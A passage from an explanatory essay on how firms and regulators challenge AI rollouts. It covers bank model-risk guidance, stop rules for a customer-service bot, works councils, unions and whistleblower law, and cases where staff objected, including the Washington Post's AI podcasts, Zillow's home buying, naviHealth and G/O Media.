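The agencies kept effective challenge but tied scrutiny more closely to a model's materiality, which depends on what the bank uses it for and how much of the business it affects. A bank that decides a model is immaterial may need to do little more than list it and monitor its performance. According to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, the old guidance was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while in the new guidance the agencies also recognise the risk of not using models.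 An insurer that waits too long to adopt a good claims system faces a similar risk.

SR 26-2 is not binding, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The American Banker article on unanswered questions suggests that the guidance may therefore matter more than its legal status implies. Regulators also issued SR 11-7 as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, concluded that it was a rule.

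In urgent cases, a bank can use a model before validation, and this exception may be a loophole. Regulators set no deadline for finishing the validation, and a sponsor under pressure can call almost any launch urgent. A bank could close the loophole by making every early approval expire after 60 days.

SR 26-2 would cover the example bank's loan model if the model used ordinary statistics or machine learning. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the bank's customer service bot, and the bank would have to decide for itself how much challenge the bot needs.

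### What regulators have done since

Bank examiners had started asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for new guidance, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

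In April, the federal agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They were still planning it in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The OCC took a larger step on 4 November, when it gave its examiners a framework for evaluating AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence".) The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and it covers independent challenge, among other subjects. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, the bank's bot would need much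 more review if it could issue refunds than if it only answered questions.

The framework is a guide to what examiners may ask. It does not require banks to do anything new, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. A bank that could not say who had challenged its bot would probably have a difficult examination, but the OCC does not require such a challenge before launch.

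### When review becomes paperwork

Critics of independent review often say that it produces documents instead of better decisions. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, has made a similar complaint about bank examiners. Starling Insights quotes him as saying that they want to cite "every possible thing on the planet, including the kitchen sink", which he argues distracts from serious financial risks. His example was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. On this account, supervisors had identified the hazards but did not compel the bank to act, even though they had legal powers over it.

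In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule on when examiners may issue formal criticisms. The OCC (2026) presented its changes as a way to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes a move away from concerns about process and documentation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

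The two sides disagree partly over whether poor process is an early sign of harm. A bank that cannot show who tested its bot may not have lost any money yet. An examiner who waits for a material loss may be too late to protect customers, but one who writes up every missing form may make an important warning easy to miss.

The same problem can arise inside a firm. The American Banker article that traces SR 11-7 to the financial crisis notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, and argues that such controls were not designed to challenge decisions rather than confirm them. Both companies collapsed in accounting scandals, so they are hardly typical, but they show that having a review body is little evidence that decisions are being challenged.

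The number of rejections also doesn't show whether a review body works. If validators approve 98 of 100 models, they may be approving everything without scrutiny, or the developers may be fixing flaws in advance because they know someone will look. Comparing each model as submitted with the version that went live is more informative, because it shows whether the review changed the model or only its documentation. A bank could also plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and see whether the validators find it.

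Some paperwork is useful, since without it nobody can check what happened to an objection. The record can be short, but it needs to include the objection, the reply, what changed as a result, and the name of anyone who overruled the objection.

### Stop rules and stage gates

A stage gate is a point at which a project needs approval to continue, such as the start of a pilot, the launch, or an extension to more users. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates" can support a bank's governance. Reviewers can object at a gate, but the people who approve the project can still explain away a bad pilot. A stop rule makes this harder because the approvers have agreed in advance what result halts the project.

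For the customer service bot, the bank could adopt this rule before the pilot begins:

1. On 30 April, two employees from outside the project check a random sample of 400 pilot conversations.
2. The bank does not launch if the bot gave a seriously wrong answer in more than 12 of them (3%), or revealed another customer's data in even one.
3. If the bot fails, the engineers may fix it and repeat the test once, on new conversations.
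4. Only the chief risk officer may override the rule. The override must give reasons in writing, go to the board and expire after 60 days.
5. After launch, the checkers repeat the test every month. If the bot fails, human staff take over its conversations within a day.

The bank could base the 3% limit on the error rate of its human staff. It should also work out how often the rule would give the wrong result from a sample. A bot that is seriously wrong 2% of the time would fail this part of the test about 6% of the time, and one that is seriously wrong 5% of the time would pass about 4% of the time.

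A smaller sample would make the rule much weaker. If the checkers read only 100 conversations and allowed three errors, the bot with a 5% error rate would pass 26% of the time. The rule limits the number of attempts because a sponsor who could repeat this test until the bot passed would succeed within three attempts about 59% of the time (1 − 0.74³), without improving the bot.

The sample is also too small to rule out rare disasters. If the bot reveals someone's data once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no example (0.999⁴⁰⁰). The bank therefore needs testers to attack the bot and try to extract data.

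A test with no agreed consequence is easy to ignore. The Washington Post released its AI podcasts despite poor results in its own pre-launch tests. Even with a stop rule, a sponsor can avoid a formal override by arguing afterwards that an answer was not "seriously" wrong, leaving out unusual conversations, or extending the pilot until the results improve. The experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that the people who chose the bot would be especially tempted to do this. The bank can make this harder by writing down examples of serious errors beforehand and letting the checkers, rather than the project team, draw the sample.

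Some reviewers do enforce their conditions. When CommonSpirit's committee ended the AI scribe contract described earlier, its requirements on patient data worked much like a stop rule, and it had the authority to enforce them. One success that a hospital association chose to publicise does not show how often such committees reject or change proposals. A hospital could publish each year how many proposals its committee rejected or changed, and why.

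Overrides are sometimes right. A bot that makes 13 errors in the sample may be no worse than the staff it would replace, and another month's delay could be expensive. But the chief risk officer could also be giving in to pressure from the chief executive. To tell the difference, the bank can record the error rate the officer predicts at each override and compare it with the result of the next monthly test. If the bot keeps doing worse than the officer predicted, the board should make overrides harder to get.

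The vendor's contract can also undermine the rule. If the bank commits to three years of fees before the pilot, stopping the project will save little money, which gives the sponsor a strong argument for continuing. Before signing, the bank should therefore negotiate the right to end the contract without penalty if the bot fails the test.

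## Unions, works councils and whistleblowing

A chief executive who sets up a review committee can also ignore it or close it. Employees are in a stronger position when a law or contract requires the firm to respond to them. In many countries a union can negotiate a collective agreement, a contract that covers a whole group of staff. Employees in Germany and some other countries can also elect a works council, which represents them inside the firm and is legally separate from any union. An employee without a representative can still blow the whistle by reporting wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it.

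### Information, consultation, consent and outside decisions

Employees' rights over AI differ in how much they require of the firm.

| Right | What the firm has to do | Where it can apply to AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell staff or their representatives about the system | German Works Constitution Act, section 90; EU AI Act, Article 26(7) |
| Consultation | Discuss the plan and consider objections, after which it may go ahead anyway | Works Constitution Act, sections 90 and 111; consultation clauses in Australian workplace agreements |
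| Consent | Get the representatives' agreement first | Works Constitution Act, sections 87 and 95 |
| Outside decision | Answer to a third party, which may be able to impose a settlement | German conciliation boards; Australia's Fair Work Commission; arbitration under US union contracts |

In Germany, an employer must tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and discuss how they will affect staff. It also needs the council's consent for technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which the courts interpret to include systems that are capable of such monitoring even if they aren't used for it. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense, which gives it some of the expertise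 that bank regulators expect of an effective challenger. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington, advises companies to check early whether they must involve the council, for uses ranging from drafting documents to personnel decisions.

A works council's right of consent mainly protects employees from surveillance. A council could block a chatbot that records how fast each employee works, but might have no veto over one that gives customers wrong answers and records nothing about staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what they did in those accounts, so it did not need the council's consent. A council with a veto over monitoring may still be able to trade its consent for a longer pilot or better training.

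*AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study of German companies, describes companies that removed personnel functions from the jurisdiction of local works councils. Some participants did not regard older machine-learning systems, such as those that estimate which employees will leave, as "actual AI". A council that asks for a list of AI systems may therefore get an incomplete one, and would do better to ask about all software that evaluates people.

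A works agreement between a council and an employer binds the employer for a set term and takes months to end, according to an employers' guide from the CHRO Association. This stops management from quietly dropping a safeguard, but it could also preserve an objection that a newer model has made obsolete. The agreement could include a date for repeating the tests behind the objection.

The EU AI Act gives employees only a right to be informed. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must tell the workers who will be subject to it, and their representatives. This duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, promotion and performance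 monitoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

A bot that answers customers' calls would not normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act would not normally require a European bank to tell staff before installing one, even if the bank planned to cut their jobs. Redundancy law might still require it to consult them.

### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia

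The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, says the Commonwealth Bank of Australia began using an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). It also handled identity checks and account balances, and reportedly reduced calls by 2,000 a week (MPA, *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*). In late July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs.

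Employees told the union that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and making team leaders answer the phones. The union asked the bank for its evidence. In *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union complained that the bank had not substantiated the figure of 2,000, would not release its health and safety risk assessment, and would not explain how it had chosen the 45 jobs. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

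In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised, said it should have been more thorough, and promised to review its processes. The 45 employees could keep their roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

The bank's public statement did not mention call volumes or withdraw the claim about the bot. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports a more specific admission, that management had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites the Australian Financial Review for a similar concession that calls had risen. The bank never conceded the union's claim that the job cuts were a cynical attempt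 to save money in the name of innovation.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the bank introduced the bot. If demand then grew by 3,000 calls a week and the bot handled 2,000, staff would have 51,000 to answer. The bot would be saving work, but the bank would still need all its people.

Even without the growth in demand, 2,000 calls a week look like a weak reason to cut 45 jobs, since that is about nine calls per employee per day. If each call took ten minutes, which is long for a balance check, they would take 333 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. The 45 may have had other duties that the bank thought it could do without, but anyone reviewing the business case could have done this calculation and asked about the other 35 jobs.

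It is hard to tell how much the Fair Work Commission contributed to the reversal. The commission had not ruled, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* mentions another hearing due on 25 August. The bank was also facing bad publicity, and the government was discussing AI regulation with unions that week. But a bank may find a tribunal harder to ignore than a team leader's remark about overtime, especially if a hearing would show that its figures were wrong.

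The bank reversed the job cuts but kept the bot, which iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* still described as sorting incoming calls. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had worked for the bank for 25 years and had spent the last few training a different chatbot. According to Rose's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*, Sullivan told the bank's leaders at the annual meeting in October that some employees had been offered different jobs from the ones they had lost, and the chairman replied, "We made a mistake."

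The bank's use of AI continued to grow, and by May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without human help, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that the bank's South African contractor had eliminated hundreds of chat support jobs. People Matters (2026) notes that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy duties in Australian law, so these workers probably could not use the route that had worked for the 45.

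Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the Finance Sector Union counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026. Not all were due to AI, and the bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. The union had demanded a ban on forced redundancies due to AI, earlier consultation, and the right to have the commission decide any dispute under the agreement. Its summary of the deal, *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2026* (2026), lists an AI committee and a new provision on workforce change and retraining, but not the ban. Staff voted on the agreement in November. An AI committee could hear about rising call volumes before the bank announces cuts, but its value will depend on whether it can see the bank's figures and whether the bank has to respond to it.

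### Politico and its journalists

The journalists' union at Politico, a US news organisation, had a more specific contract. It required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The dispute concerned two tools. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate to the homepage without human editing. Report-Builder produced policy reports for paying subscribers, citing the work of named journalists. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and, when management did not resolve them, went to arbitration.

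Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* that management defended the tools as experiments to which the usual editorial standards did not apply. But these experiments reached the public under Politico's name, and an error could mislead readers whatever the company called the tool. Firms need some freedom to experiment, and a pilot that had to be perfect would be pointless, but a private trial with editors checking the output would have fitted management's argument better.

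The arbitrator ruled against Politico in November 2025. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025) reports that both tools had made factual errors or misinterpreted their material, and that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain. NewsGuild is the union's parent organisation and chose which findings to publicise. Politico's leaders told staff in a statement that they respected the decision but stressed that the company had to adapt quickly (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, 2025).

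The ruling led to more negotiation, and in May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *VICTORY* announced. Unlike the bank's staff, the journalists got the systems withdrawn. But they waited 21 months, during which a tool with known errors could go on producing reports. With sixty days' notice, they could have shown management the errors before any subscriber saw them.

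### Defending jobs and improving decisions

An employer could object that unions and works councils exist to protect their members and will oppose a good system as readily as a bad one. As in the earlier example of 100 AI projects, a veto is worthwhile only if objectors flag bad projects sufficiently more often than good ones. A union that opposes every project involving job cuts does not meet that condition.

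The union's evidence can still be valuable, since anyone can check call logs and overtime records. A union also has a reason to look for evidence that the system's sponsor would rather not find. An outside body that examines both sides' evidence can therefore benefit from a biased objector, much as a court benefits from lawyers who each argue for one side.

Protecting jobs and making good decisions go together when a firm has overestimated how much work an AI system can take over, as the Commonwealth Bank apparently did. They also go together when bad output damages employees' reputations. Politico's journalists, for example, had a personal interest in accuracy because Report-Builder cited their work.

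The two conflict when AI does a job well with fewer people. If customers got what they needed in nearly nine out of ten of the bank's chats in 2026, keeping every chat worker would have protected jobs at considerable expense. But a chat can also end without human help because the customer gave up. Representatives can also fail in the opposite direction. A works council might accept an unreliable claims system in return for a promise that nobody will lose their job, and leave customers to bear the errors.

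Such a promise benefits the firm. A claims handler whose job is safe has less reason to exaggerate the system's errors, so management can take the handler's objections more seriously and may also hear more of them.

Whether adopting AI is a good decision also depends on whether workers' losses are counted. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that displaces workers while raising productivity very little. Suppose an AI system saves a firm $1 million in wages and costs $0.9 million, while the people it replaces lose $0.6 million in earnings before they find other work. The firm gains $0.1 million, but the firm and the workers together lose $0.5 million. If a works council negotiates $0.2 million for retraining and severance, the firm will drop the project. With the same payment, the firm would still adopt a system that cost the same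 but saved $3 million, because it would gain $1.9 million.

### Studies of works councils and technology

The best quantitative evidence on works councils concerns robots. ZEW's *Technologisation* summarises a study that combined a survey of German workplaces from 2015 to 2018 with staff employment records. The researchers compared how employees fared after robots arrived in plants with and without a works council. Robots raised productivity more in plants with a council. Schlenker, one of the researchers, attributes this to councils making sure that plants install suitable robots and train their workforce.

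That explanation fits the idea that objections improve adoption, but plants with works councils differ from others in ways that are hard to control for. They tend to be larger, for example, and may have better managers. The result could also reflect which robots the plants bought. If councils discourage marginal projects, the remaining ones will have higher average gains, even if some abandoned projects would have been worthwhile. Factory robots also do more predictable work than a language model that answers customers.

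Works councils do not seem to stop companies from adopting technology. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel found works councils in just over 10% of highly digitalised German companies and in 9.7% of much less advanced ones, a difference that was not significant. In 2018, more than 90% of managements either agreed with their works council from the outset or negotiated a joint solution. These data predate generative AI and do not show whether the councils won real changes or gave way.

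More recent evidence about AI comes from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which surveyed 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Whether employees accept AI often depends on the works council's involvement, according to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*. Councils may get flaws fixed, or staff may trust a system their representatives have approved. It may also be that firms with good labour relations involve the council and have willing employees anyway. Acceptance, like uptake, is a poor measure of whether adoption was wise.

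### Internal whistleblowing systems

Many employees have no representative to take up their objections. Only 13.1% of Australian workers belonged to a union in August 2024, and the US figure is 9.9%, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. About one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. For employees without a representative, the most formal route inside the firm is often a whistleblowing hotline.

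In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined reports that employees of listed US companies made through a large hotline provider. Companies with more reports later faced fewer significant lawsuits and paid less in government fines and settlements. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, the same researchers estimated that one extra standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

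These results suggest that many hotline reports are a good sign for a firm, though a board might take them as a sign of trouble. They do not prove that the hotline prevented the lawsuits, because the researchers could not assign hotlines or reports at random, and a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most of the reports were probably about matters such as harassment, theft and accounting. Lawsuits are also only one sign of harm, since a customer whose valid claim an AI system rejects may never sue.

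Hotlines can also make problems with AI hard to report. A form that requires the employee to name the wrongdoer and choose between fraud, harassment and theft has no obvious place for a system that wrongly rejects claims. The firm could add a category for harmful automated decisions and send those reports to someone outside the project who can suspend the system.

### Legal protection for employees who report harmful AI

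The law may protect an insurance claims handler who is dismissed after discovering and reporting that the company's AI system is rejecting valid claims. This protection usually depends on whether the system's behaviour is illegal, not only on whether it is harmful.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach of EU law in fields such as consumer protection, financial services and personal data. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the act itself. Workers are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, and they do not have to work for the company that built the AI system. Firms with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also report directly to the authorities.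 If an employer dismisses a worker after a report and the case goes to court, the employer has to prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the report.

An employee who reports only that the system is slow or less accurate than the people it replaced may have no such protection. Going to a journalist is also riskier, because the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public faces imminent danger.

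Protection in the United States is patchier. Civil rights law can protect an employee who objects to a hiring tool that seems to discriminate, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect someone at a listed company who reports suspected fraud against shareholders. Labour law can protect employees who act together over working conditions, even without a union, but it generally excludes supervisors, who may know most about a system's errors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of companies that develop the most powerful models, but it would not help a claims handler at an insurer that only uses one.

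The whistleblower provisions in Australia's Corporations Act cover reports of misconduct at companies, but generally not personal work-related grievances. A bank employee who objected only to losing their own job would probably need the dispute procedure that the union used. If the employee had evidence that a bot was misleading customers about fees, the whistleblower provisions would be more likely to apply.

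The handler should therefore work out which law the system may be breaking and describe the possible breach in the report. "The system rejects valid storm claims, which may breach our duty to handle claims fairly" is easier to bring within a whistleblower law than "the AI is unreliable". A dated copy of the report also gives the handler a record if the insurer retaliates.

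## AI rollouts that staff objected to

Objections to an AI system usually stay inside the firm, but a few rollouts have left a public record in leaked documents, lawsuits or rulings. The useful questions about each are who knew of the problem, who raised it, who heard about it, what the firm changed and how the rollout turned out.

The evidence about these cases varies greatly in strength. An allegation is one side's claim in a dispute. Testimony is a statement under oath, which the other side can usually challenge. A finding is what a court, arbitrator or similar body concludes after examining the evidence. Much of what the public knows comes instead from journalists who obtained internal documents or spoke to employees.

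### The Washington Post's personalised podcasts

On 10 December 2025, The Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast to registered users of its app. The software chose about four news stories to suit each listener, and two AI voices discussed each one for less than two minutes (Digiday, *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*). One language model turned each article into a script, and a second checked the script for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*).

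The Post had tested the scripts before the release, and Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports the results from an internal summary. Testers passed or failed each script, and those from the newsroom judged whether it was fit to publish. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The reviewers concluded that more small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk." The product review team still recommended going ahead, proposing to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and to label the podcasts as a work in progress that could contain errors.

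The failure rate overstates how many scripts had a serious error, because the Post told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. But a podcast contains several scripts, which makes even a much lower rate a problem. Suppose only one in ten of the failed scripts contained something that a newspaper would have to correct. Taking the lowest failure rate, that is 6.8% of scripts, and the chance that a podcast of four stories contains at least one such error is

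1 − (1 − 0.068)⁴ ≈ 0.25,

or about one podcast in four. This assumes that errors in different scripts are unrelated and that the released scripts were no better than the tested ones.

Within 48 hours of the release of the Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts, people at the paper had found invented quotations, misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). Dozens of employees objected in the newsroom's Slack channel on standards, according to *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’* (Darcy, 2025). One editor wrote, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately." The head of standards, Karen Pensiero, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". The union asked why its members should support a technology that the paper held to a lower standard than its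 journalists.

The most important warning came earlier, from the testers. They recorded the errors, and the people who recommended the release had the test results. In experiments on the deaf effect, decision makers tended to ignore messengers who lacked credibility or had no duty to report. That description hardly fits the testers at the Post, which had asked them for their verdict.

A likelier explanation is that the product team and the newsroom disagreed about what a bad result meant. The Rebooting Show's *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, an interview with the Post's technology chief, Vineet Khosla, introduces the subject as a collision between "a legacy shaped by perfection and a future shaped by iteration". An editor would consider a script with an invented quotation unpublishable, while a product manager can see it as an ordinary bug in an early version.

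The product team also had commercial reasons to hurry. The Post was losing subscribers and wanted younger listeners, and Yahoo released almost the same product that week. A senior product manager at a rival news organisation told Tani that users often ask for personalised products, and thought the Post was right to try one.

The company publicly defended the podcast as a beta, a test version that the public can use. A spokesperson said that the Post fully launches a product only if its beta succeeds with customers. A public test can show what a newsroom cannot find out for itself, such as whether anyone wants a podcast with artificial hosts. It also lets the company withdraw the product before relying on it.

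However, this beta was poorly suited to the problem the testers had found. Bailey Kattleman, the head of product, told Digiday that the Post would judge the podcast by how often listeners returned and how much they engaged with it. Listeners who don't know that a quotation is invented may keep returning, so the podcast could pass its beta with the errors still in it. The Post also planned to promote the podcast through app notifications, which would expose more people to the errors than a test of accuracy required.

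The clearest change was a relabelling, in the terms of the first section. The app advised listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against the original articles. This is sensible advice, but listeners can't follow it while driving, and they would have little need of the podcast if they read all the articles.

The Post could have used AI more narrowly. The New Yorker uses AI voices to read out articles that people wrote, and its editor told Semafor that readers had largely embraced them. An AI voice reading an edited article may mispronounce a name, but it is unlikely to invent a quotation. Business Insider used AI to write stories but had human editors oversee them. At the time of the Post's release, Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen of these stories, one of which needed a minor correction. Neither example proves that the same approach would have attracted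 young listeners to the Post.

The Post kept publishing the podcasts. A few days after the release, TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the Post would continue them. In May 2026, the notes to MIT Sloan Management Review's interview with Khosla, *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*, described the Post as still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. McQuarrie's short product notice from June 2026, *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences*, listed the podcast as available, though it may only repeat the original announcement.

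None of these accounts gives a new failure rate, so they do not show whether iteration worked. Language models have improved a lot since December 2025, and the product may have too. The Post could find out by having its newsroom testers repeat the pass-or-fail test on this month's scripts. If 5% failed, the editors' objection to the current podcast would be much weaker, but they would still have been right about the version the paper released.

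### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, began to buy houses, renovate them and resell them quickly. It based its offers on a pricing algorithm's estimates, which its analysts adjusted. The fullest account of what staff thought of those offers is the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which investors accuse Zillow of misleading them. The investors' lawyers wrote it, drawing on press reports and anonymous former employees, so its claims about events inside the company are allegations.

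According to the complaint, house prices rose faster in early 2021 than Zillow's model predicted, so the company was offering too little for houses. It made more on each sale than it had intended but missed its purchasing targets. That spring it began Project Ketchup, a drive to catch up with its rival Opendoor. Instead of changing the algorithm, the company added a percentage to the price that the algorithm and the analysts had set. One former employee believed that the first increase averaged about 4% and that the total reached 7% to 8% by July. Another could see the added amount in the pricing spreadsheet but could not change it, and recalled weekly emails telling analysts not to be "alarmed".

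Zillow reportedly meant to make no more than about 2% on a house and to earn its money mainly from fees. If it expected to resell a house for $300,000, a 7.5% increase would bring its offer to $322,500. The extra $22,500 is nearly four times the $6,000 it would make at a 2% profit. The increase made sense only if the model's estimate was still well below what the house would sell for a few months later.

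Employees objected on Slack and in meetings to the prices Zillow was paying, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in the complaint. Managers mostly left the concerns unaddressed or replied that the model was working as intended. Bloomberg similarly reported that managers told worried staff it was all part of the plan. Zillow did plan to pay more, but these replies did not address whether the increase was too large.

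If the complaint's allegations are true, the Zillow employees who objected were defending the algorithm's prices, and their own, against managers who wanted to buy more houses, even though people often cite Zillow as a firm that trusted an algorithm too far. Someone who objects to an AI rollout may therefore want the firm to follow the system more closely, and an executive who treats every objection as hostility to technology would miss this.

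Zillow's purchases rose from about 1,800 houses in the first quarter of 2021 to 9,680 in the third. In November the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. His explanation is compatible with the employees', because a firm that forecasts badly loses more if it also pays extra for every house.

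No court has decided which explanation is right. A federal judge largely declined to dismiss the investors' case and held, among other things, that the investors had adequately alleged that senior executives had information contradicting their public statements (Shearman, *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*). At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The investors told the Supreme Court in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the evidence ran to more than 1,000 pages. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*).

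Three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, it will not hold the trial scheduled for September 2027, and no jury will weigh the former employees' accounts. Because the case was about what Zillow told its investors, a jury could have found that Zillow misled them without deciding whether the staff who objected to the prices were right.

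The staff may have been right to object only to the later increases. If the model's estimates were 4% too low in the spring, the first increase corrected them, and an analyst who opposed any increase in May was wrong then but would have been right to oppose a further 4% in July. The most useful objection would have included a figure, such as Zillow's expected average loss per house if prices stopped rising, and a date for checking it.

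### UnitedHealth's naviHealth unit

naviHealth, a company owned by the US health insurer UnitedHealth, managed the care of older patients after they left hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with earlier ones and estimated how many days of rehabilitation the patient would need. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that naviHealth had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Former employees told STAT that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if a patient qualified for more care.

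For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a case manager's patients, one patient could stay longer as long as another left early. Either way, it put pressure on the judgement of the people who knew the patients. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. That may be true of the software, but if employees are afraid to depart from a prediction, it has much the same effect as a decision.

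The former employees gave their accounts to journalists, not under oath. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth the same month, alleging that patients who appealed a denial of care won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials. These figures are weak evidence of how often the algorithm was wrong, because the few patients who appealed probably had unusually strong cases.

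In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients, without deciding whether it had. The closest thing to an official finding is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. It found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the employees' accounts, but the figures do not show how much of it the algorithm caused.

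A naviHealth case manager who thought a prediction was wrong would normally express that by giving the patient more days, but under the target, doing so counted as poor performance. Managers therefore did not need to silence anyone in a meeting. A firm that sets such targets also learns less about how well its AI system works. If staff follow the prediction nearly every time, the length of patients' stays will match it, and the algorithm will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to go home.

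### G/O Media's AI-written articles

G/O Media, which owned several US news and entertainment websites, including the technology site Gizmodo, began publishing AI-written articles in July 2023. According to The Washington Post, the editor-in-chief told James Whitbrook, a deputy editor at Gizmodo, in a note that the articles were coming. About ten minutes later, a chronological list of *Star Wars* films and series appeared under the name "Gizmodo Bot".

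Whitbrook, who had not seen the list before it appeared, sent the editor-in-chief 18 concerns, corrections and comments. The list's only purpose was to give the right order, but it put one series in the wrong place and left out others. Whitbrook knew the subject, and anyone could check the errors. G/O Media's editorial director told staff that the company was eager to act on feedback, but it went on publishing AI-written articles. That September it also replaced the staff of Gizmodo's Spanish-language site with machine translation.

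The policy's effect on G/O Media is hard to judge. The company sold Gizmodo in 2024, but it was selling many of its sites then, and their owners had problems besides AI. The harm to readers from a muddled *Star Wars* list was small. The case mainly shows why timing matters, since an editor with ten minutes' notice can do little except complain afterwards. With a day's notice, Whitbrook could have corrected the list before publication, and management would have learned how much human editing the articles needed, which it had to know to judge whether they saved money.

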